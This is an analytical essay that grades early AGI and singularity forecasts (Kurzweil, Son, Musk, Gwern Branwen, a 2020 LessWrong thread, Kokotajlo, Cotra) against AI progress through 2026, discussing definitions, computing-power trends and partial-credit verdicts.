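# AGI forecasts from the years of r/singularity's early "Singularity Predictions" threads, checked against later progress

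## The threads, the forum and the evidence that remains

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange to predict. The Reddit forum r/singularity is about this and related ideas, such as human enhancement. Once a year the forum holds a "Singularity Predictions" thread, associated with the user kevinmise, where people predict when human-level AI and the singularity will arrive. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. The early threads, from the late 2010s to 2021, are now old enough to check. For example, a 2018 forecast of human-level AI by 2022 could now be judged right or wrong.

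The cases below are public forecasts made outside the threads during the same years. This account does not draw on the threads' entries, so it can't show which commenters were right or how users answered old threads. The public forecasts are weak evidence of how accurate the forum's predictions were, because people who publish forecasts under their own names are not a sample of its users.

### Who was there

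The forum was small in those years. Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a page in a third-party directory of online communities, lists about 5,000 new members in 2017, 17,000 in 2019, 42,000 in 2021 and 1.6 million in 2023. Its yearly counts from 2013 to 2021 add up to about 129,000. The forum now has some 4.0 million members, so roughly 3% of them had joined by the end of 2021.

These numbers are rough. Hive Index gives no figure for 2022, but its figures for the other years already add up to slightly more than the total, so the 2023 figure may include people who joined in 2022. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To*, another third-party page, lists 3.8 million members, which barely changes the share. Neither count includes people who read without joining.

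Still, the gap is so wide that most people who now read an early thread probably weren't on the forum when it was posted. They know about ChatGPT, which the original posters did not. If the forum's mood changed between 2019 and 2024, the gap also means that new members may have caused the change more than existing members changing their minds.

### What the dates are dates of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. Forecasters do not all use the words this way, and AGI is the less precise of the two. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the term AGI "not very useful" because abilities arrive unevenly and there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI. On this view, a system could be a national security concern and still not count as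 AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by its authors, collects the definitions of AGI in use. OpenAI's founding charter defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions require a system that automates AI research, or one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One group scores AI against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult; GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%.

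The choice can move a date by years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which combines its users' estimates, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed a question about a system that is general only in a weak sense. At the end of October 2025 the combined estimate was October 2027. The same page showed June 2033 for a companion question about a "general" system, without the "weakly". That is a difference of more than five years, on one site, on one day. The stricter question has demanding terms. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on another forecasting site, the system must reliably get through a two-hour conversation, with images and audio as well as text, in which human judges put difficult questions to it. Someone who wrote "AGI 2028" and someone who wrote "AGI 2033" might have agreed about everything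 except the meaning of the letters. (Surveys of experts show a far larger gap: the researchers whom Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled in 2023 gave even odds of machines outdoing people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116.)

The date in a forecast can also be ambiguous about which stage of an event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

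"Singularity" has a longer history and an even less settled meaning. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every kind of intellectual work could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) built on this argument. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought greater-than-human intelligence would bring about the singularity, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Without such intelligence, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches.

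Vinge allowed for several routes to the singularity, including the improvement of human minds through closer links with computers, and these routes later became competing meanings of the term. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) distinguishes a singularity of artificial superintelligence, which writers often picture as a disaster, from one in which people merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. A forecast that gives only a date for "the singularity" could refer to either.

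### Kurzweil's dates

The best-known predictions of the period came from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who converse with it could not tell it from a person, and that the singularity would follow around 2045. He repeated the 2029 date in a 2019 talk that the technology summit COSM reported. In a later interview with Science Friday he kept both dates, though he thought a machine would probably pass the Turing test sooner. By the singularity, Kurzweil means humans merging with AI. Penguin, the publisher of one of his later books, describes this as connecting human brains directly with AI and so multiplying human intelligence a millionfold.

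The 2045 date rests on a calculation about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page that dates from 2015, reconstructs it. Kurzweil takes all living human brains together to perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and that the world will be spending about $10¹² a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's new hardware will perform

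10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second,

which is as much as the whole of humanity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. The same yearly spending then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, and this is the point that Kurzweil calls the singularity.

Kurzweil chooses a factor of a billion, rather than one or a thousand, because he thinks the events of the early 2030s will not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds this reasoning unclear, and it does look like the weakest step in his argument. Doubling the world's thinking capacity every year would already be enormously disruptive if the hardware really did the thinking. The billion works better as an upper bound, a level by which something drastic should have happened, than as a forecast of when. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with the existing stock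 of brains, but this slip matters little if computers last only a few years.

The larger gap in Kurzweil's argument is software. He agreed that hardware was not enough, and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He wrote that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that working models of the brain followed closely behind the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with the hardware trend, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready on time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites an earlier complaint, from 2006, about the rigor of *The Singularity Is Near*. It also finds little consensus on whether or when AGI will come.

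The systems that have since come closest to Kurzweil's 2029 milestone are large language models, which learn by predicting text. Their developers built them without a working model of the brain. If a machine passes a strict Turing test by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but wrong about an important part of his reasoning.

### What happened from 2019 to 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. GPT-3 followed in mid-2020. It was more than a hundred times larger and could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This encouraged believers in the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models with more data and computing power keep gaining general abilities. On November 30, 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let people use a model from the same family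 through a simple chat window. Sarma and colleagues note that it reached 100 million users within two months.

Forecasters writing at the end of 2018 had seen none of these systems. Those writing at the end of 2020 had seen GPT-3, but had no evidence that the general public would want to talk to a language model every day.

Progress after that was fast. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal score, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 the evaluation group METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated its "time horizon" at nearly five hours. The model succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. In February 2026 OpenAI described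 a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first to have been "instrumental in creating itself".

By December 2026 even those results look dated. The strongest models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. But no system has yet met the terms of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stricter of the site's two AGI questions. The combined estimate in early December 2026 was April 15, 2030, about three years earlier than its October 2025 estimate.

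### Four verdicts

Each forecast can receive one of four verdicts. It is met if what it predicted happened by the date it gave, and missed if that date passed without it happening. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, which is a miss, though he hedged it. A forecast is still open if its date lies ahead, as both of Kurzweil's do.

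The remaining verdict, right in direction but wrong in date, is for forecasts whose event came outside the stated time, or has come in large part but not in full. Scorekeepers often don't use this category. AI Forecast Ledger, a small public tracker, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and recorded one hit and four misses. Hit-or-miss grading is simple, but it counts a forecast that came true a year late the same as one that never came true. That difference matters a lot when judging whether a forecaster understood where the technology was going, though it may matter less to someone who had to plan around the date.

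The extra verdict is also easy to abuse, because a forecast like "AI will improve" is always right in direction. To earn credit, a forecast has to name something specific enough that it could have failed to appear.

The verdict on Vinge's forecast also depends on wording. The abstract of the 1993 essay gives thirty years for "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", so Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, a page on an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, marks the forecast incorrect as of 2023. A few paragraphs into the essay, Vinge mentions a complaint by the writer Charles Platt that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the last thirty years. To avoid the same ambiguity, Vinge then names years, and would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That sentence is the fairer one to grade because Vinge wrote it to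 pin the forecast down, and by that reading the forecast remains open until the end of 2030.

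## Confident near-term forecasts whose dates passed

The deadlines for three short-range forecasts from this period have passed. In 2020 a blogger wrote that AGI was one to three years away. According to one archive, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, said in 2017 that computers would beat people on IQ tests within a year. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

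### AGI by 2023

The blogger phylliidadev made the prediction on Facebook in 2020. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) revisits it and quotes a comment from the original discussion.

The reasoning started from what people were getting GPT-3 to do with prompts alone. The essayist Gwern lists arithmetic, translation, unscrambling anagrams and analogy questions from an American college entrance test, all without training for those tasks. Success depended heavily on wording. Someone would report that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and later someone else would find a prompt that got it to do so reliably. phylliidadev drew on a maxim credited to Gwern that tests can prove an ability is present, but never that it is absent.

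The 2020 comment also argues from GPT-3, which seemed to be getting close to human performance at using language. GPT-3's one task, predicting the next word, is extremely general because the text could be academic research, a conversation in a Turing test or a piece of reasoning. The comment concludes that a system that outdid people at this task might have general intelligence, and that this "may happen soon".

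The maxim is correct as logic. One working prompt proves that an ability exists, while a failed prompt proves only that this prompt failed. But repeated failures still count as evidence. Suppose the odds are even that a model has some ability, and that a skilled user would find a working prompt half the time if it does. After four such users have failed independently, the probability that the ability is there is

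(1/2)⁴ ÷ ((1/2)⁴ + 1) ≈ 6%.

If each user is clumsy and would succeed one time in ten, four failures lower the probability only to about 40%. So the maxim was a good reply to critics who gave up after a prompt or two, but a poor reason to ignore failures that persisted after many good attempts.

The argument for a specific date is much weaker. If a critic's list of failures proves little, then we don't know what GPT-3 could do, so we can't conclude that it could do nearly everything. Predicting AGI by 2023 also requires knowing how far GPT-3 was from AGI and how fast the gap would close, and the maxim helps with neither. phylliidadev assumed, without measurements to support either claim, that GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI and that major improvements in the design of language models were coming.

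Other people who saw GPT-3 made similar leaps. In July 2020 the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2020) published a message from a correspondent who cited how fast the GPT models were growing. The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, had grown about tenfold from the first GPT to GPT-2 in eight months, and about a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in fourteen. The correspondent had previously expected AGI in 20 to 50 years, but could now imagine future textbooks dating the emergence of "preliminary AGI" to 2020 or 2021. Nobody knew how many parameters AGI would need, so the growth rate could not show when it would arrive.

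Even after GPT-3's release, the AI researcher Alex Irpan put the chance of AGI at only 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070 (Irpan, 2024). This August 2020 forecast defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. After ChatGPT and GPT-4, Irpan moved the 10% date up to 2028 and left the other two dates unchanged.

By the follow-up in August 2023, GPT-4 was available, and phylliidadev considered it very close to human performance with language. But ChatGPT was often wrong, for example in mathematics and code, and users couldn't teach it to be right the way they would teach a person. Language models could in theory do some jobs 80 to 90% of the time, which was too unreliable to automate them. A job with ten steps, each of which goes right 90% of the time, comes out right only about 35% of the time. The forecast's three years ended without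 AGI.

phylliidadev conceded quite a lot. It had been naïve to think GPT-3 was most of the way to AGI. The expected improvements in design had not come: researchers had tried many alternatives to the transformer, the 2017 design behind these models, and none did better at large sizes. Robotics had turned out to be "really hard", and predicting words would not solve it. There is far less data on physical movement than there is text, and in fields such as self-driving the last one or two percent of cases can take 10 to 15 years.

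The follow-up also contends that ChatGPT proved Gwern wrong. GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did, but only with careful prompting, so those abilities were effectively unavailable to the public. "Wrong" is too strong, because the maxim is about what a model can do, while the correction is about what people get out of it. But what people get out of a model matters more for a forecast about AI taking over human work.

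The user phylliidadev still defended the central idea that predicting the next word is enough for AGI, and thought only the timing was off. A joking rule of thumb, to multiply any software engineer's estimate by six, turned one to three years into 6 to 18, or 2026 to 2038. That window is still open, but the factor of six wasn't based on anything about AI. The central idea has held up better than the date, since large language models have become far more general. But their developers also came to rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, so the later progress doesn't show that next-word prediction would have been enough by itself.

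### Son and the IQ test

According to the archive Boys Who Cried AI, Son said in a 2017 keynote, "Within one year, computers will surpass human beings on the IQ test." The archive marks the claim as wrong in 2018.

Son gave a keynote on February 27, 2017 at Mobile World Congress, a phone-industry conference in Barcelona. Six press reports of the keynote omit the sentence about IQ tests and give a forecast with a much longer horizon. VentureBeat (2017) quotes Son as saying, "I believe this singularity is coming in the next 30 years". *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) likewise reports his forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence within three decades.

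According to Sabin's *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity*, Son expected a chip to have more transistors than a human brain has neurons by 2018. Total Telecom (2017) and a Reuters story in Fortune, *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), report the same claim and date, though the Reuters story calls the transistors "brain cells". These reports mention IQ only in the 30-year vision, where a computer reaches an IQ of 10,000.

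The archive's quotation is therefore unconfirmed. Six reporters could all have omitted the line, or Son could have said it somewhere else. Someone could also have combined the 2018 transistor count with the later IQ figure.

If Son did say it, the forecast was clearly wrong. In early 2018 AI was strong only in narrow areas, and OpenAI had not yet published the first GPT. Son seemed to know this, because in a 2017 interview, transcribed in Spaceship's *Masayoshi Son* (2018), he named chess, Go and weather forecasting as things computers already did better than people, and predicted that they would do the same in "most of the subjects that we are thinking" within 30 years.

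Son's 30-year forecast, which stays open until 2047, compares the number of transistors on a chip with the number of neurons in the brain. He treated them as the same kind of thing because both switch on and off. He put the brain at 30 billion neurons, though Futurism points out that the usual estimate is 86 billion. He said the exact number didn't matter, and on his own assumptions he was right, because he expected chips to have a million times more transistors in 30 years. That is about 20 doublings, or one every 18 months, so an error of a factor of three would move the date by a little over two years.

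Son's comparison leaves out the software, as Kurzweil's calculation largely did. A million times more switches make a computer smarter only if someone knows how to use them. The IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning either. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 15, so 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above average, far beyond what any test could measure.

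Son also had a financial interest in his forecast, which is a reason to discount his confidence. In the same speech, he used the coming singularity to explain why SoftBank had bought the chip designer ARM for about $32 billion and was raising a $100 billion investment fund. But if he had wanted to create urgency, he could have picked a date much closer than 2047.

### Musk's five years

In a late July 2020 interview with Maureen Dowd of the New York Times, Musk said that we were heading for a situation where AI is "vastly smarter than humans" and that "that time frame is less than five years from now" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk*, 2020). He added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell in five years", only that "things get unstable or weird".

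Boys Who Cried AI ends its quotation before that last part. The cut makes Musk sound more apocalyptic than he was, but it doesn't make his forecast any firmer, because the missing words are about what would follow from very capable AI. Musk's only hedge about how capable AI would be, and when, was "I think". The five years would have no purpose if "headed toward" promised only movement in that direction.

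Musk gave two reasons for his forecast. The National Interest's *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Overtake Humanity in 5 Years* reports that he drew confidence from working with AI at Tesla. He also thought very smart people overlooked AI because they could not believe a computer would ever be as smart as they are, which The Independent quotes him calling "hubris". He may well have been right about them, but accepting that machines can outdo people gives no reason to predict 2025 rather than 2060.

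The five years ended in late July 2025, the month Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents were already good at programming jobs with many steps, but they were much weaker at other work. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport looked for equally capable agents outside programming that year and found none. AI was better than most people at some hard tasks but far from vastly smarter than humans in general, so this forecast was also wrong.

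By then, Musk had already replaced his 2020 forecast with a later date for a smaller achievement. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he guessed AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. His forecast for AI surpassing all humans combined has also slipped, from by 2029 when he spoke in 2024 to by 2031 when he spoke in 2026, according to entries in Boys Who Cried AI. Fortune adds that his forecasts are often premature, particularly for products he is selling, and gives self-driving Teslas and a flight to Mars by 2024 as examples.

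### How much a loose definition helps

A defender of these forecasts could reply that they had the direction right, and that under a loose enough definition of AGI the date was right too. Matuschak, a researcher who designs software for learning, calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and argues that it does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task. By this definition, phylliidadev's forecast came true months before its deadline, when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

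But counting only short tasks excludes most of what people do at work, where a task can last for weeks and depend on what someone learned the month before. "A Definition of AGI", which scores AI against a well-educated adult, gave GPT-4 only 27%. phylliidadev didn't use this defence either, and wrote that ChatGPT seemed to have something missing even with very good prompts.

It is a better defence of the forecast's direction. phylliidadev bet on one method, text prediction, when it could easily have stalled. Systems built on text prediction produced the later advances in software and mathematics. That is enough to change the verdict from "missed" to "right in direction but wrong in date".

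The loose definition of AGI is less of a defense for Musk's forecast, because "vastly smarter than humans" is a high bar under any definition. His prediction that things would get "unstable or weird" looks better, but it is too vague to have failed. The IQ claim can't be defended this way at all, because an IQ test is one of the few fixed measures in this subject.

All three forecasters had noticed real progress: working prompts, denser chips and rapid advances at Tesla. But that progress didn't show how far away human-level AI was, so it couldn't supply a date. Unlike Son, phylliidadev and Musk also mistook having good answers to AI skeptics for a sign that AGI was near.

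The forecasters differ most in what they did next. phylliidadev published an explanation of the error and a much wider window. Musk has moved his dates later as they approached, while Son has moved his earlier. In 2017 Son expected what he called superintelligence by 2047. In October 2023 he expected AGI within ten years, according to a Reuters report carried by CNN (2023). By June 2026, according to OECD's *SoftBank CEO Predicts Superintelligent AI Within Two Years, Urges Governance* (2026), he expected superintelligence within two years, almost twenty years earlier than he had forecast in 2017.

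## Forecasts that saw language models and synthetic media coming

phylliidadev's 2020 forecast had the method roughly right and the date wrong. Other forecasters of those years had a clearer idea of what was coming, and their methods and dates also need separate grades.

### Synthetic media

In December 2017, the writer Yuli Ban concluded that AI would reliably produce any kind of media within ten to fifteen years. Ban thought the first big public demonstrations of synthetic media (text, images, sound or video generated by AI) were probably only five years away. Ban described this forecast in a 2023 essay on LessWrong, so the wording depends on Ban's memory.

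The five-year forecast came true almost to the month. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which make pictures from written descriptions, became available to the public in 2022, and ChatGPT followed at the end of November. The longer forecast runs until December 2032.

Ban has unusually vivid mental imagery, and wondered whether a computer could "hallucinate" films and songs in the same way. The 2023 essay argues more fully that, because every digital picture is an arrangement of pixels and every recording is a series of sound samples, a system that controls both could in principle produce any picture or recording. This shows that synthetic media is possible, but it was just as true in 1990, so it can't be the source of a five-year forecast, and Ban gives no calculation for the date.

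Ban was also wrong about the mechanism. The forecast relied on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes and another learns to detect them. The image generators of 2022 were mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

Most of Ban's other errors came from caution. Ban thought nobody would have these tools on a home computer within five years, but Stable Diffusion ran on one. Ban also didn't expect films and 3D worlds to take off until 2027. In 2018 and 2019, when the public saw little progress, Ban worried that the whole forecast was too bold. By 2023, Ban thought the abilities forecast for 2027 were likely "by next year". In February 2024, OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its video model Sora, which partly supports the revised forecast.

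The 2023 essay may have overcorrected in predicting that automated cartoons will match Pixar from the start. Its argument is that for a diffusion model, a cheap cartoon and an expensive film differ only in the prompt. That could be true of a single frame, but a film has to keep its characters and plot consistent for ninety minutes, and Ban had already noted that these models lost coherence over long works.

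### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous essayist who was the source of phylliidadev's maxim about prompts, did have a theory of how general intelligence could arise. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that scaling up simple networks could be enough to produce it.

The argument starts with predicting text. An untrained model needs 8 bits of information for each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 bits its sentences start to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. The errors that separate a good model from a person are rare but difficult, such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer or forgetting that a character has died. Getting every "he" and "she" right saves less than 0.02 bits per character. To remove these last errors, a model has to learn about cause and effect, logic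 and people's intentions.

Branwen argues that memorizing the data, instead of learning any of this, is easiest for a network only while the data are limited. No network has room for every sum on the internet, and with enough examples, a general procedure for addition takes less space than a list of answers.

The remaining step is to show that larger models really do keep improving. OpenAI's researchers had found that a model's loss, its average prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as training uses more computing power. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives the curve was

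L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the loss and C is the computing power in petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). A thousand times more computing power multiplies the loss by 1000^(−0.048) ≈ 0.72, a cut of 28%. That is a small return on a huge increase, but on Branwen's account the last part of the loss is where the most valuable abilities are.

Branwen had long doubted this argument, which seemed to him like a magic trick. He thought the method might need more text than exists, or that the networks might stall. GPT-3 removed much of that doubt. He had suspected that the curve would start to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and was still on it. It could also learn tasks from a prompt, an ability nobody had designed. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, from 2024, Branwen calls GPT-3 "the crucial test", because such a large model should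 have been unimpressive if scaling had been an illusion. Training it had cost only about $5 million, so companies could afford to scale much further.

None of this gives a date for AGI, and the 2020 essay doesn't include one. The curve predicts a model's loss, but nobody knew which abilities the next 28% would bring. Branwen raised this question himself and answered, "I don't know".

Branwen was wrong about how other companies would react. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because rival laboratories didn't believe in scaling. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and OpenAI's rivals rushed to catch up. Branwen has since called this his "most important wrong prediction", though he maintains that nobody could have foreseen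 the reaction.

Branwen's predictions about the technology were more accurate. In the same 2022 essay, he expected video to be the next medium AI would master and suggested that automated mathematical proof might soon improve rapidly, three years before Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score. But his belief in scale had not helped him predict which design would succeed. He wrote that nobody had expected diffusion models to take over image generation.

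Before 2010, Branwen expected AGI well after 2050. After neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, his expected date moved about two years closer every year. In the 2024 interview, he took 2028, which he called Anthropic's timeline, as a good starting point for personal planning. He argued that people who put off a project for three years lose little if AGI doesn't arrive, which is a reason to plan around 2028 even if they think a later date is more likely.

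### The LessWrong thread of August 2020

Three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, LessWrong users posted their timelines in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines*. The thread is the closest open parallel to those on r/singularity, though its participants used a tool to spread their probabilities over many years instead of naming a single year. At the start of September, the combined forecast, weighted by readers' votes, put the chance of AGI by June 2047 at 50%.

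Based on the growth of computing power, one participant predicted that world-transforming AI would probably arrive within about five years if five more orders of magnitude of computing power (a factor of 100,000) were enough to produce it. The participant thought it fairly likely that this would be enough, and accepted the risk of looking foolish.

Five orders of magnitude in five years means a tenfold increase every year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post that uses data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that computing power for training the leading models grew about 3.6-fold a year, or about 600-fold over five years. Better algorithms also made each unit of computing power go further. With both included, "effective" computing power grew about 10.7-fold a year, or about 140,000-fold over five years. By this more generous measure, the participant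 was about right about growth, and the five orders of magnitude arrived on schedule in 2025. But the participant was wrong to expect that this would be enough to produce AI that transforms the world.

Another entry began with a rule that uses no information about AI: a thing has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, so it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives the probability that AGI arrives within the next t years as

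t ÷ (t + 64),

which is 25% for about 21 years and 50% for 64 years, or 2084. But if existing methods could scale up to AGI, the participant put a 50% probability on the years 2028 to 2045. The final forecast combined the two. Much of the difference between an early and a late date therefore came from one question, whether the current methods would work.

One participant, who worked on very large language models and also knew the chips well, argued that AGI is physically impossible on ordinary computers because parts can't be smaller than atoms, chips can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. The participant thought quantum computers might make AGI possible between 2035 and 2037, and that otherwise it would probably never happen. The physical limits are real, but the participant was clearly wrong to predict that the industry would hit them within a couple of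 years and that models would then "not improve much further".

Few people changed their minds in public. According to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, two participants revised their forecasts in its comments, and several others did so elsewhere.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, posted a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote his best guess for 2022, then assumed it had happened and wrote his best guess for 2023, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

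Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that at each stage he asked what the obvious next step was. Developers could train a text-predicting model to hold a conversation, then train it to write notes to itself before answering. After that, several models could divide up a task and check each other's work, an arrangement he called a "bureaucracy". The last two steps are close to how reasoning models and teams of AI agents now work.

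Collier's interview and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) both review Kokotajlo's hits and misses. Neither is fully independent, since he was grading himself in the interview and the blog's author was helping him with his next forecast, but many of the claims are easy to check.

| Claim | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue covers the cost of training a model within about a year | 2023 | Met. OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 (Collier) |
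| The US and China are in a "chip battle", with export controls | 2024 | Right in direction but wrong in date. The US restricted exports in late 2022 (Astral Codex Ten) |
| New factories begin to ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Missed. Most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse (Collier) |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Right in direction but wrong in date. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of an online league in 2022 |
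| Developers let models run longer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Met. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024 |
| Censorship and AI propaganda divide the internet into political territories | 2026 | Missed, though the effect of AI propaganda is hard to measure (Collier) |

The Diplomacy claim is weaker than it looks in the table because Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a machine, and Kokotajlo believes they could have exploited it if they had known. He had also expected developers to build AI agents by training language models on games. Useful agents arrived about when he expected, but developers mostly trained them on programming, mathematics and web research.

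He also reminded Collier that he had predicted no self-driving cars, as evidence that he hadn't overestimated progress in the physical world. It is doubtful that this counts as a correct prediction, because the story has no self-driving cars in 2023, the year California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly results add up to 19 fully right, nine partly right and seven wrong, though the post's own totals for the last two groups are each one too low. Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully right, but only seven of the 16 about 2024 were. The grading took about an hour and was mostly intuitive, so a stricter or more lenient grader could easily have scored several claims differently. For example, the grader thought Kokotajlo was wrong to predict that hype would begin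 to fade in 2024, while a commenter thought he was exactly right.

The grader's impression was that the technical claims did better than the social ones. One technical claim was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was also Epoch AI's central estimate that June. The technical claims were probably easier to get right because Kokotajlo could work out each step from the one before, while the spread of propaganda depended on what companies and political parties chose to do. He now thinks he may have been wrong to assume that technology companies would keep trying to influence political debate.

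### Right about the method, wrong about the date

Kokotajlo's published story stops before AGI. He has said that his median date for AGI when he wrote it was around 2029, so that forecast is still open. His successful predictions about chatbots and agents are some evidence that he understood the technology, but they don't test his estimate of how far it was from AGI.

A 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as Biological Anchors, is the clearest case of a forecast that anticipated how AI would progress but did not expect AGI soon. Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, using comparisons such as the human brain, and then how soon developers would have that much. She correctly expected progress to come from scaling, and Astral Codex Ten credits her with roughly predicting the boom in data centers. But her forecast for AGI centered on the 2050s.

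Most of the trouble came from one number. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition. She said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The real figure for leading AI models was about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If AGI is twelve orders of magnitude away, steady growth at the two rates gives

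12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years and 12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Cotra's model is more complicated than this, but the calculation shows how one wrong growth rate can move the date by a decade. According to Astral Codex Ten, her conclusion was twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this claim is also a forecast, though probably a good one.

Cotra and the LessWrong participant with the five-year forecast both reasoned from computing power, but their dates were more than 25 years apart. The participant expected AGI too soon, and Cotra underestimated how fast the industry was moving. Dario Amodei, who worked on scaling at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, also expected AGI too soon. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei had expected it by now. Ban, by contrast, gave a good date for the first demonstrations but got the mechanism wrong.

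Branwen recalls that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, used hardware trends to predict a first general system around 2019, somewhat human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. The first two predictions fit GPT-2 and the agents of 2025 fairly well, and the third is still open.

### Are these just the lucky ones?

People still read these forecasts largely because they came true. If enough people write detailed stories about the future, one of them will look prophetic by chance, and nobody will go back to grade the rest. Kokotajlo's 19 correct claims don't rule out chance, because they aren't independent. His predictions of hype, startups and revenue followed fairly naturally from his guess that companies would turn language models into popular chatbots.

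Luck is still a poor explanation for the central guess. Kokotajlo recalls that when he posted the story, people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it seemed about right. If so, he was describing what a small group of well-informed people already expected. But he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

The problem affects the LessWrong thread less, because its participants all posted before anyone knew the outcome and the failed forecasts remain alongside the successful ones. All of the participants could have seen GPT-3 by then, but their forecasts still differed by decades.

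The predictions a forecaster makes after becoming known for being right are a fairer test. Branwen's 2022 essay did well on technology and badly on what companies would do. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, their own assessment for the AI Futures Project, found that progress had run at roughly 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace. They were again right about the direction, but this time their dates were too early.

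## How old forecasts look in hindsight

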